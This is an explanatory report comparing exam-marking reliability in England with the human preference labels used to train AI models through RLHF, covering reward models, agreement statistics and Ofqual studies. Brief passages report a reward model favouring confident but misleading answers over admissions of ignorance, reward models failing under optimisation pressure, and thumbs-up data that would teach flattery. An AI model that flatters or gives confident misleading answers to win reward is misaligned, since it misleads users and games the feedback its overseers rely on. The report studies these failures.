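# Lessons from exam marking reliability for human feedback used to train AI

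## How exams are marked and how human judgements train AI

School exams and AI chatbots both depend on people who read written answers and record their opinions as data. In an exam, the data are marks, which decide a candidate's grade. In AI development, the data are labels, which record how good a person thought an answer was or which of two answers they thought was better. Developers use these labels to train a model to give answers that people like. This report calls people who mark exams examiners, people who judge AI outputs labellers, and both groups raters. Raters disagree with one another, and exam boards have measured how much for over a century. The boards have also built a system of checks to manage the disagreement, whereas paid labelling of language-model outputs is less than a decade old.

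### One answer through an exam board

Pupils in England take GCSEs at about sixteen and A levels at about eighteen. Several exam boards, regulated by Ofqual, set and mark the papers. Dickens reports in *Inside the exams factory* that roughly 72,000 examiners, nearly all of them current or retired teachers, marked more than 16 million scripts in summer 2024 (a script is one candidate's whole answer paper).

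When a candidate writes a page on the causes of the First World War in the space printed under a 16-mark question, the examiner who marks it may see nothing else that candidate wrote. *Journey of a script* (Hawcroft, 2022) describes the process at the exam board AQA. A courier takes the script to a scanning centre, where staff slice the edge off the paper, scan the pages and link the images to the candidate's entry record. Software then splits the images into single questions, called items, and sends different items to different examiners, who each mark the same item for many candidates. Boards have worked this way for about two decades. Ofqual's *Quality of marking review of literature on item level marking research* (2014) dates on-screen marking to 2003, when the board Pearson Edexcel introduced it. One attraction of splitting scripts is that an examiner cannot be influenced by a candidate's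 other answers without having read them. When candidates write in a separate booklet, as they typically do for long essays, AQA sends the whole paper to one examiner instead.

Examiners do not know the candidate's name or school, and they work from a mark scheme, a set of written criteria for awarding marks. Before they mark live scripts, they go through a process called standardisation. AQA's *Quality assessment* explains that a panel of senior examiners marks a set of answers, each examiner marks the same set, and a team leader goes through any differences until satisfied that the examiner can apply the scheme. Checks continue during marking. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) says that most boards mix seed items, answers that senior examiners have already marked, into the examiner's normal work, and may stop an examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones.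 For longer essay-type answers, AQA prefers to have two examiners mark the same answer, with a senior examiner deciding if they are more than a few marks apart. AQA also looks for examiners who mark suspiciously fast or leave part of the mark range unused.

If the page gets 11 out of 16, the board adds this to the marks for the other items, and then combines the paper with any others the candidate sat in the subject. Papers vary in difficulty from year to year, so once most of the marking is done, senior examiners set the lowest total that earns each grade. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains that statistics on this year's and earlier candidates suggest where a boundary should lie, and the examiners then compare scripts near that point with scripts from the previous year's boundary. If the boundary falls at 118 and the candidate has 117, one more mark for the war essay would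 have raised the grade. A candidate who thinks the marking was wrong can apply for a review, which the board gives to a different examiner.

### One prompt through RLHF

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model is good at continuing a passage but poor at answering a question. Developers fix this with further training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, who wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and then compared answers from the resulting model.

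In an example prompt from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A model might generate two responses. Response A is sympathetic and recommends one quick run-through and then rest. Response B briskly tells the user to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking. If a labeller reads both and picks A, that choice is a preference label. The labeller may not give a mark or a reason. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons at a time by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

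Labellers cannot read everything a model will produce during training, so the developer builds a stand-in for them. This is the reward model, usually a language model altered so that it puts out a single number for a prompt and response. Nobody tells it what the number should be. It learns from the choices alone, by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two quality scores into the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

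$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If the reward model scores the sympathetic response 1.5 and the brisk one 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73. This amounts to a prediction that about 73 in 100 labellers would choose A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, and a single reward score, unlike an exam mark, has no meaning on its own.

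Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice. In the example, the model gave A a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B. The correction is larger when the model gave the choice a lower probability. A label for A widens the gap between the scores in proportion to 0.27 (one minus 0.73), and a label for B narrows it in proportion to 0.73. If 100 labellers judged this pair and 73 chose A, these corrections would nearly cancel and the gap would settle at about 1. In practice a pair may have only one label, and the reward model has to learn such proportions from many similar pairs. Either way, a split vote is useful because it indicates how far apart the two responses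 are.

There is some evidence that differences in score predict people's choices as the formula implies. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, compared these differences with how often people chose the higher-scoring response. The match was very close for a reward model trained only on judgements of helpfulness, and slightly worse for one also trained on judgements of harm.

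Then comes the reinforcement learning. The developer feeds the language model new prompts, the reward model scores its responses, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues did not let it chase the score freely. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$ they rewarded

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

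where the fraction compares how probable the response is under the model in training with how probable it was under the model they started from, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response that the starting model would hardly ever have written therefore needs a much higher score to be worth producing. The reason for the leash is that a reward model is only an estimate, and a bad one for text unlike anything the labellers saw. Bai and colleagues found that theirs failed significantly as training pushed towards much higher scores.

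Training methods have changed since 2022. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats RLHF as one stage among several and describes AI models taking over much of the work of comparing responses. Leading developers have not made public how they divide that work between people and models, but Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

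### Ratings, rubrics and thumbs-up

The most common form of judgement in RLHF is a choice between two responses, but the form closest to an exam mark is a rating of a single response on a scale, say from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". Ouyang and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 to evaluate their finished models. For training, developers often convert ratings into pairs, for instance by matching the top-rated response with a randomly chosen lower one. This loses much of the detail, including the size of the gap between the two ratings, whereas an exam board could hardly treat 11 and 15 out of 16 as the same result. Comparisons can lose detail too. Bai and colleagues let labellers say how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. Meta used the strength of preferences in training Llama 2, but stopped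 doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

A rubric is the AI counterpart of a mark scheme. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It has ten criteria. Some are hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and others are looser principles, such as leaving out needless detail. A language model checks the response against the criteria, and the result becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training on such checklists clearly beat training on plain scale ratings. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) value rubrics for making explicit the reasons that a single score hides. However, human judgement is involved less directly here, since a language model often writes the rubric as well as applying it.

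The cheapest judgements to collect come from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward signal built from the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's response. Few responses get a heart, but a large service collects enough to train on, and hearts correlate with longer-term satisfaction. However, users choose which responses to judge, and this biases the feedback. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project to improve chat models already in public use, reports that people seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a sensible one, and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to give it at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thank you or good night, so a model trained on thumbs would learn to flatter. The developers used predicted thumbs only as an extra score for ranking candidate responses,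 and kept them out of reinforcement learning. Exam marking avoids this sort of bias because examiners have to mark every answer allocated to them.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which the same work would get the same result from another rater or on another occasion. Validity is the extent to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Ofqual requires every qualification it regulates to be as reliable and valid as possible. A mark that depends heavily on who gave it cannot be a good measure of the work, but high reliability does not guarantee validity.

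If every examiner on a history paper gave neat handwriting two extra marks without noticing, a second examiner would agree with the first, and a re-mark would confirm the original mark. Reliability would be excellent, but the marks would partly measure handwriting. Seed items would not reveal the problem either if the senior examiners who marked them had the same habit.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic told their labellers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the labellers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. To the extent that labellers share this habit, they will agree with each other and still be wrong. The reward model had a similar weakness. It was right 86% of the time in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but three of its mistakes stood out because it made them with high confidence. In all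 three, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer containing misleading information above an admission of ignorance. One would expect it to learn this from people who reward answers for sounding well informed.

### What the judgements are for

Ofqual's *Introduction to the concept of reliability* (2013) describes the regulator's job as making sure that candidates "get the results they deserve". This is a commitment to each candidate separately. Even if errors average out to zero across the whole entry, the candidate on 117 marks may still get the wrong result, and much of the system, including the right to a review, exists to protect that person. Splitting a script between examiners helps because a harsh examiner then affects only some of the items, but one candidate's paper has few items over which errors can cancel.

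Unlike a correct exam mark, a correct preference label is not owed to anyone. The label is used to help fit a reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues fitted theirs on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. In the example of 100 labels for the two replies about the presentation, if one labeller accidentally chooses the wrong reply and the split becomes 72 to 28, the fitted gap between the scores falls from 0.99 to 0.94, which will rarely matter. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to buy more labels than to check each one, but an exam board can't accept errors in some candidates' marks in exchange for marking more candidates. Buying more labels only helps with accidental errors that go in different directions. If most labellers are misled by dead links, collecting ten times as many labels will teach the model the same preference more firmly.

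Examiners and labellers may also be answering different questions. Examiners are supposed to apply the standard in the mark scheme, whatever their own taste in essays. Labelling can be set up in two ways, which *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive labelling, people apply one written standard whatever they think of it, while in descriptive labelling they give their own views and researchers treat the variety of answers as a finding. When people in the study sorted tweets into hateful and not hateful, those given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more often than those asked for their personal feeling.

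The early RLHF projects differed in how much guidance they gave labellers. Ouyang and colleagues came close to exam practice, providing training, detailed written instructions and a chat room for queries. Even so, they asked labellers to work out what the user who wrote the prompt had wanted, which is neither a fixed standard nor the labeller's own preference. They also changed the priorities, putting helpfulness first in the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Bai and colleagues largely let labellers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" meant, hoping that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Yet they merged the answers into a single reward model, as if the labellers had all applied one standard. Röttger and colleagues warn against this middle ground, where a dataset neither records a range of opinion in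 a usable form nor applies one standard consistently. They also point out that when a project asks for personal views, the rate of agreement shows how subjective the task is, not how well the labellers did it. Exam boards can stop an examiner who strays from the agreed mark, but a project that asks for personal views has no agreed mark to check labellers against.

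## How much examiners and AI labellers disagree

Researchers measure how much raters disagree by having two or more of them rate the same work separately and comparing the results. There are several ways to summarise the comparison as a single number, and two of them can give opposite impressions of the same raters.

### Measures of agreement

Bramley (2007), in *Quantifying marker agreement*, describes a hypothetical examiner who marks 90 answers to a three-mark question. A senior examiner has already decided the correct mark for each answer, and the table shows how often the hypothetical examiner gave each mark.

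| Examiner's mark | Correct mark 0 | Correct mark 1 | Correct mark 2 | Correct mark 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave 0 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Gave 1 | 2 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Gave 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 3 | 31 |
| Gave 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Total | 14 | 23 | 33 | 20 | 90 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers on which the two marks match. The matches lie on the diagonal, and 11 + 18 + 26 + 15 = 70, so exact agreement is 70/90, or 78%. Adjacent agreement also counts the 16 answers on which the marks are one apart, so it is 86/90, or 96%. This figure is high partly because it is hard to miss by more than one on a scale with only four possible marks. The examiner marked too low 14 times and too high only six times, which suggests the examiner was slightly harsh.

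Correlation measures how far two sets of marks rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and in this table it is 0.80. It ignores whether one rater is harsher than another, so an examiner who gave every answer one mark too many would have a correlation of 1 and an exact agreement of zero. A high correlation can also hide large gaps between marks. In another of Bramley's examples, two sets of marks for a 20-mark essay correlate at 0.90, although the examiner was at least three marks out on several essays.

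Cohen's kappa is an attempt to allow for lucky matches. If $p_o$ is the exact agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement one would expect by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement expected if the examiner had given out the same marks at random. The examiner gave zero to 17 of 90 answers, and the correct mark was zero for 14 of 90, so both marks would be zero about 3% of the time (17/90 × 14/90). Adding the equivalent figures for the other marks gives 27%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or 0.70, so the examiner's agreement with the correct marks was 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

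Plain kappa counts a gap of three marks as no worse than a gap of one. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each gap by its square, so a three-mark gap counts nine times as much:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{sum of squared gaps observed}}{\text{sum of squared gaps expected by chance}}$$

The squared gaps in the table add up to 37. If the examiner had given the same marks in random order, the squared gaps would add up to about 180 on average, so the weighted kappa is 1 − 37/180, or 0.79. This is close to the correlation, but consistent harshness by an examiner would lower the weighted kappa without changing the correlation.

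Kappa can be lower when most of the work falls into one category, even if raters agree just as often. Suppose two raters sort two sets of 100 AI responses into acceptable and unacceptable. The first set is balanced, and nearly all the responses in the second are acceptable. The raters disagree on eight responses in each set, with each rater the stricter one on four, but kappa is lower for the second set.

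| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 46 | 91 |
| Both say unacceptable | 46 | 1 |
| They differ | 8 | 8 |
| Exact agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.16 |

In the skewed set, two raters who each called 95% of responses acceptable without reading them would agree about 90% of the time. Skew also lowers correlation. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) cites a demonstration that two raters can agree 96% of the time while their scores correlate at only 0.39.

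Bramley advises exam boards to avoid kappa, partly because it shifts with the mix of marks and partly because nobody doubts that examiners can do better than chance. In Bramley's view, how far they fall short of perfection matters more. This advice seems right for an ordinary exam question, but in the skewed set the low kappa is a useful warning. Nine responses drew an objection from at least one rater, and the raters agreed about only one of the nine, so the 92% agreement rate is close to meaningless if the purpose was to find unacceptable responses.

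This problem mostly doesn't affect preference labels. A developer can shuffle the order of the two responses, so that labellers choose the one shown first about half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. For example, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

Correlation also depends on how varied the work is. If all the candidates had written equally good essays, every difference between their marks would be error, and two examiners' marks would hardly correlate at all, however small the differences. An alternative that Meadows and Billington describe is the standard error of measurement, which is the standard deviation of the errors, in marks. If $r$ is the reliability of the marking on a scale from 0 to 1, then

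$$\text{standard error} = \text{standard deviation of marks} \times \sqrt{1-r}$$

If candidates' marks have a standard deviation of 16 and a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is 16 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 5 marks. A candidate's true mark will be within 5 marks of the mark awarded about 68% of the time, and within 10 marks about 95%. If the same examiners marked a more uniform group, with a standard deviation of 8, the reliability would fall to about 0.6 even though the typical error was still 5 marks.

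### Early studies of marking

The economist Francis Edgeworth worked out the basis of this approach in 1888. He defined the true value of a piece of Latin prose as the average mark that equally competent judges would give it (Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational Measurement*). Marks can't be checked against a more precise instrument, as kitchen scales can, so an average of rough measurements has to do. Edgeworth also saw that error has several sources, including the examiner and the choice of questions, and that the error from each shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

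Two years later, Edgeworth summarised the evidence in *Problems in Probabilities*. When 28 highly competent examiners marked the same piece of Latin prose, the typical gap between two of them was 20% of the average mark. In other exams the gap ranged from 15% for school papers in geometry and history to 28% for 400 English compositions, each marked by two examiners. To test the idea that judgements scatter around the truth, Edgeworth also asked 96 people to guess his weight, and the average guess was correct. Averaging worked less well when he asked how many five-pound notes weigh as much as a gold sovereign. The answer was about six, but about half of the 80 guesses were 50 or more. Most guesses were too high, so averaging could not correct them.

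In 1912 the Americans Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent two pupils' English papers to 200 schools and analysed the marks of 142 teachers. Meadows and Billington report that the marks for one paper ran from 50 to 98 out of 100. Brimi's *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (2011) adds that 22 teachers failed a paper that the pupil's own teacher had passed. The next year Starch and Elliott found even more disagreement in mathematics and history. According to *What We Know About Grading*, this led them to blame the examiner and the method rather than the subject.

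These ranges are a poor guide to modern exams. The teachers had no shared mark scheme, their schools had different pass marks, and some of them marked down untidy mathematics while others ignored it. A range also depends entirely on the two most extreme marks, so it tends to grow with the number of markers. Still, sharing some criteria does not solve the problem by itself. Brimi repeated the exercise with teachers from one school district who had all been trained in the same seven traits of good writing, but who each had to decide how many points a trait was worth. The 73 who used a 100-point scale gave the same essay marks from 50 to 96.

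Organised examiners could agree far more closely, even in Starch and Elliott's day. A letter to the editor of *Dartmouth Alumni Magazine* described a check on the College Entrance Examination Board's papers from June 1921, in which two readers independently marked each of 413 algebra papers and 396 geometry papers. Their marks correlated at 0.986 for algebra and 0.956 for geometry.

In the 1930s, the educationist Philip Hartog led a British inquiry into exam marking. According to a 1935 news report, United Press Association's *Chance of Pass*, 14 experienced examiners re-marked 15 school certificate scripts that had received the same middling mark, and they produced more than 40 different marks. When they marked the same scripts again 12 to 19 months later, they changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. Examiners probably agreed with each other no more often than they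 agreed with themselves. But the test used only middling scripts, and verdicts on very good or very bad ones would have been more consistent. Hartog and his colleague Rhodes also studied university history scripts. Meadows and Billington report that the correlations between pairs of markers in that study ranged from −0.41 to 0.85 and averaged 0.44.

By the 1970s, correlations in school exams were mostly much higher. Meadows and Billington describe re-marking studies by Roger Murphy in which the correlation was 0.73 for the first paper of the 1976 English A level and 0.99 or more for mathematics papers at O level (then the main exam at sixteen). Correlations were lowest for papers with many essays and highest for papers with highly structured questions.

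### Ofqual's study of 16.4 million marks

On-screen marking has since provided much more data. In 2018 Ofqual published *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, which analysed 16.4 million marking events in GCSE, AS (a one-year course) and A-level exams at four boards. Nearly all came from seed items, for which boards call the senior examiners' mark the definitive mark. The other 198,000 came from two people marking the same answer.

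Rhead and colleagues compared examiner agreement on 6-mark questions in England with published studies from elsewhere, which found exact agreement of 46% to 75% and adjacent agreement of 87% to 98%. In the seven subjects they studied, exact agreement in England was broadly within the published range, with geography near the bottom, and adjacent agreement was within or above its range. England's rates hardly changed between 2013 and 2017. The comparison is rough because the questions, mark schemes and marking procedures abroad were different, but it suggests that examiners still disagree a good deal on medium-length answers, even in a closely supervised system.

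A one-mark error may or may not change a candidate's grade, so Rhead and colleagues worked out how likely a candidate was to get the definitive grade, the one that the definitive marks would have led to. For each question, they calculated the average and variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the differences between examiners' marks and definitive marks. They added up the averages and the variances for all the questions on the paper, and took the square root of the total variance to get the standard deviation of the error in the total mark. They then assumed that the errors follow a normal curve, and found how much of the curve lies between the two nearest grade boundaries.

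Suppose that a grade runs from 60 marks to 70, that errors average zero, and that their standard deviation is 5. For a script with a definitive total of $m$, the chance of the definitive grade is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{70-m}{5}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{60-m}{5}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a normal curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

| Definitive total | Marks to the boundary below | Marks to the boundary above | Chance of the definitive grade |
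|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5 | 5 | 68% |
| 61 | 1 | 9 | 54% |
| 60 | 0 | 10 | 48% |

A script in the middle of the grade keeps its grade unless the marking error is larger than one standard deviation. A script with a mark of 61 has a 42% chance of falling into the grade below and a 4% chance of rising into the one above. If candidates were spread evenly across the grade, about 61% would get the definitive grade.

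To get a figure for a whole exam, Rhead and colleagues averaged these chances over the marks that candidates got. The result depends on how wide the grades are as well as on the marking. In the example, halving the errors would raise the average from 61% to 80%, and so would making the grades 20 marks wide. When an exam paper bunches candidates' marks together, the grade boundaries have to be close together, so the same standard of marking produces more wrong grades.

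Combining papers has a similar effect. With three papers like the one in the example, each grade would be 30 marks wide, but the standard deviation of the error would rise only from 5 to 8.7 (5 × √3), because some errors cancel. A candidate in the middle of a grade would have a 92% chance of getting that grade. A candidate one mark above the boundary would have a 55% chance, hardly better than before, but far fewer candidates would be that close to a boundary.

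For complete qualifications, a candidate's chance of receiving the definitive grade ranged from 0.52 in English language and literature to 0.96 in mathematics. The chance of being within one grade of it was above 0.95 in every qualification. Many mathematics questions are short and have one correct answer, whereas two examiners may give an essay slightly different marks that are both defensible. The method counts any departure from the definitive mark as an error, so some of the 48% of candidates in English language and literature who did not receive the definitive grade may still have received a defensible one.

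Some of the assumptions could make the figures too high or too low. Rhead and colleagues treated errors on different questions as unrelated, which is reasonable when different examiners mark them, and assumed that computers mark multiple-choice questions perfectly. They also assumed that the pre-marked answers were about as hard to mark as any others. If a board picked only straightforward answers, its marking would look more reliable than it was, while picking unusual ones to test its examiners would have the opposite effect. The method also leaves out other sources of luck, such as which questions came up.

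As a check, Ofqual ran a second study, *Marking consistency studies*. For each of 23 exam papers, Holmes, Morin and colleagues had up to eight examiners mark the same 100 scripts. The marks were slightly more spread out than in live marking, perhaps because nobody's grade depended on them. But disagreement on each paper correlated very highly with the figure from live marking, so the boards' choice of pre-marked answers is unlikely to explain the large differences between subjects.

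### Agreement on preference labels

There is less to measure with preference labels, because two labellers either choose the same response or they don't. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed about 73% of the time. A separate group, who produced none of the training data, agreed 77% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), researchers who compared summaries also agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues, who did not select their labellers for agreement, found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the labellers only about 63% of the time.

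Recent work tends to describe the problem as noise, meaning labels that fail to record the preference they should. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites four papers from 2023 as evidence that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. Noise of 20% is slightly worse than an agreement rate of 73%. If two labellers are each independently wrong on 20% of pairs, they will both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%.

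### From agreement to accuracy

The same reasoning works in reverse. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, and that two labellers work independently and are each right with probability $p$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2 \quad\text{which gives}\quad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a$ = 0.73, the square root is 0.68 and $p$ is 0.84. Two labellers who disagree on 27% of pairs could therefore each be wrong on only 16% of all pairs. This reading of the InstructGPT figure is more encouraging, but it depends on assumptions that do not hold in practice. Several different situations would produce the same 73% agreement.

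| What lies behind the labels | Agreement | Labels that match the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair has a right answer and all are equally hard | 73% | 84% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious, and labellers can only guess at the other 54% | 73% | 73% |
| 10% of pairs mislead every labeller in the same way, and the rest are equally hard | 73% | 73% |
| No pair has a right answer, and 84% of people prefer one response | 73% | Does not apply |

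Pairs vary in difficulty, so the formula always overestimates accuracy. If two equally good labellers never do worse than guessing on any pair, their accuracy must lie between the agreement rate and the formula's estimate, here 73% and 84%.

Shared mistakes are more worrying because they can push accuracy below the agreement rate. In the third row, labellers agree perfectly on the pairs that mislead them, which offsets extra disagreement on other pairs. The labellers at Anthropic who preferred responses with dead web links would have raised the company's agreement rate in the same way.

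The last row shows why labels can't always be judged by their accuracy. Liu and colleagues point out that a pair of responses often has no true label, because people can legitimately prefer different ones. If 84% of people prefer response A, two labellers picked at random will agree 73% of the time, even if both read everything carefully and report their preference honestly. The arithmetic is the same as in the first row, but here the disagreements aren't errors.

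Liu and colleagues also allow for carelessness. In their model, a labeller either considers a pair properly, and chooses A with the same probability as a random member of the population, or flips a coin. If everyone who considered the pairs properly made the same choices, an agreement rate of 73% would mean that labellers were paying attention to about 68% of the pairs and flipping a coin for the rest. A developer would want to know whether this was happening, because inattention, unlike honest differences of taste, calls for better supervision. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish between the two. Giving people the same pair twice, as Hartog did with his examiners' scripts, would help, because someone with a real preference is more likely to repeat their choice than someone flipping a coin. Liu and colleagues propose monitoring labellers' self-consistency for a similar reason.

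The formula also assumes that the two raters are equally accurate. Under that assumption, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and labellers would imply that each group was right about 76% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the labellers would be right only 63% of the time.

### Close pairs and grade boundaries

Wrong grades are most common just either side of a grade boundary, and labels for the weaker response should be most common where two responses are nearly as good as each other. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this precise:

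| Gap between the two scores | Labellers who choose the higher-scoring response | Two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 51% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

If a dataset had equal numbers of pairs with each of these gaps, the third with the smallest gaps would account for 59% of the labels favouring the lower-scoring response. This figure is calculated from the formula, not observed, but labellers' choices followed the formula closely in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

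An error in a borderline case matters more in exam grading than in AI labelling. A candidate who deserves 118 marks but gets 117 may lose a whole grade, just as if the examiner had been ten marks out. A labeller who picks the slightly worse of two similar responses has made only a small mistake. Mistakes about obvious pairs do more damage, but there should be fewer of them. Exam boards therefore have a stronger reason than AI developers to pay for second opinions in borderline cases.

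### Comparing figures from different tasks

These rates are not directly comparable, so 73% agreement between labellers does not show that they are about as reliable as the better examiners of 6-mark questions. A 6-mark question has seven possible marks and a preference label has two possible values, so raters who chose at random would agree on 14% of the questions and 50% of the pairs. Also, examiners are compared with a definitive mark, whereas labellers are compared with each other. An examiner who matches the definitive mark 73% of the time is right that often, if the definitive mark is right, but two labellers who agree 73% of the time may each be right more often.

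The choice of material can affect agreement as much as the raters do, so Bramley regards comparisons as valid only when researchers have selected the work in similar ways. An AI developer, for example, could raise its agreement rate by leaving out close pairs, without its labellers getting any better at their job. Agreement can also depend on whether the second rater sees the original marks. Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, reports that correlations generally exceeded 0.95 when senior examiners re-marked scripts with those marks in view, and that agreement tends to be lower when they are hidden. Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues (2013), in *A review of literature on marking reliability research*, found no consensus on which statistics to report, or even on whether the true score is a senior examiner's mark or the average of several people's.

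One can put marks and preferences on a common footing by asking how often two examiners would agree about which of two scripts is better. If their marks follow a normal distribution and correlate at $\rho$, and someone picks the two scripts at random, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

with the angle in radians. A correlation of 0.73, the figure for the 1976 English A-level paper, gives 76%. A correlation of 0.99, typical of the mathematics papers, gives 95%. Going the other way, the 73% for InstructGPT's labellers corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66.

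This would make the labellers slightly less consistent than examiners on a paper that Murphy found the least reliably marked in its group. But the A-level candidates varied widely in ability, so many random pairs of scripts would have been easy to put in order. InstructGPT's labellers were comparing answers to the same prompt from similar models. If the examiners had been choosing between scripts all within a few marks of each other, they would have agreed much less than 76% of the time.

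## When disagreement is error and when it is legitimate

An agreement rate treats every difference between two raters alike. Suppose one examiner gives the page on the First World War 11 out of 16 and another gives it 13. The harsher examiner may have made a slip, such as skipping a paragraph, or misread the standard and demanded quotations that the mark scheme does not require. Better checking can remove both kinds of mistake. But the examiners may both have read everything correctly and differed because the essay combines excellent knowledge with a muddled argument, and the mark scheme does not settle how to weigh them. Or they may value different things in historical writing. In these last two cases, there may be nothing to correct.

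### Responses that examiners find hard to mark

In 2018 Morin, Black and colleagues tested a similar classification for Ofqual in *A study of hard-to-mark responses*. Seven groups of experienced examiners, three in biology and four in English language, each worked on 100 scripts from one paper. All the scripts had already been reviewed after the 2016 exams. Each examiner marked half of them from scratch and reviewed the other half with the original marks in view. The researchers selected responses whose marks diverged, asked the examiners to discuss why, and assigned each response one or more causes.

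| Cause of disagreement | Biology (64 responses) | English language (56 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | 23 | 2 |
| Failure to follow the mark scheme or procedure | 21 | 15 |
| Unclear what the candidate meant | 51 | 35 |
| Mark scheme too imprecise to settle the mark | 15 | 48 |

The study also gives the last English figure as 46, but that doesn't change the pattern. In biology, examiners mostly disagreed about what the candidate meant, while in English they mostly disagreed about what the answer was worth.

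Many of the lapses in biology came from scanning for keywords. One candidate wrote that the blood "vasoconstricts", and the word earned a mark even though blood vessels constrict, not blood. Another wrote that glycogen levels "would be a lot lower for the healthy man", when the correct answer was "lower *than* for the healthy man". Some examiners supplied the missing word and others did not, and at least one examiner gave each possible mark. A third candidate listed two correct features of fungal cells and two wrong ones. The mark scheme gave no guidance on extra wrong answers, so some examiners ignored them and others took off a mark.

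In English, the typical problem was a response that was good in some ways and bad in others. One candidate, writing about a school event, promised that £500 would provide a small city with clean water. Markers had to assess the quality of the writing, and it was unclear whether that included whether its claims were believable.

Error and legitimate disagreement were not always easy to separate. Some examiners guessed from the handwriting that a candidate was a boy, and one admitted, "I see football, I see band 4, straightaway." Morin and colleagues classed such shortcuts as uncertainty about the candidate's meaning, but accepted that some of the resulting marks might be errors. A guess about a candidate's sex hardly seems to justify a mark, so the table may overstate how much of the disagreement was legitimate.

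The English examiners treated the principal examiner, who sets the standard for a paper, as the final judge, and were often reluctant to reveal marks far from the principal examiner's. An error in English was largely a mark that the principal examiner would not accept. The biology examiners argued more freely. None of the proportions apply to ordinary marking, because scripts that schools send for review are harder to mark than most. The examiners could not always remember what marks they had given, so some of their explanations were guesses.

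The classification has no category for differences of taste, presumably because examiners are not supposed to mark by their own taste. This is its largest gap when applied to labels used to train AI.

### The legitimate-mark rule

Since 2016, reviews of marking in England have depended on whether a disputed mark is an error or a difference of opinion. Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* defines a marking error as a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded". The cause may be an administrative mistake, a failure to apply the mark scheme where no judgement is needed, or an unreasonable judgement.

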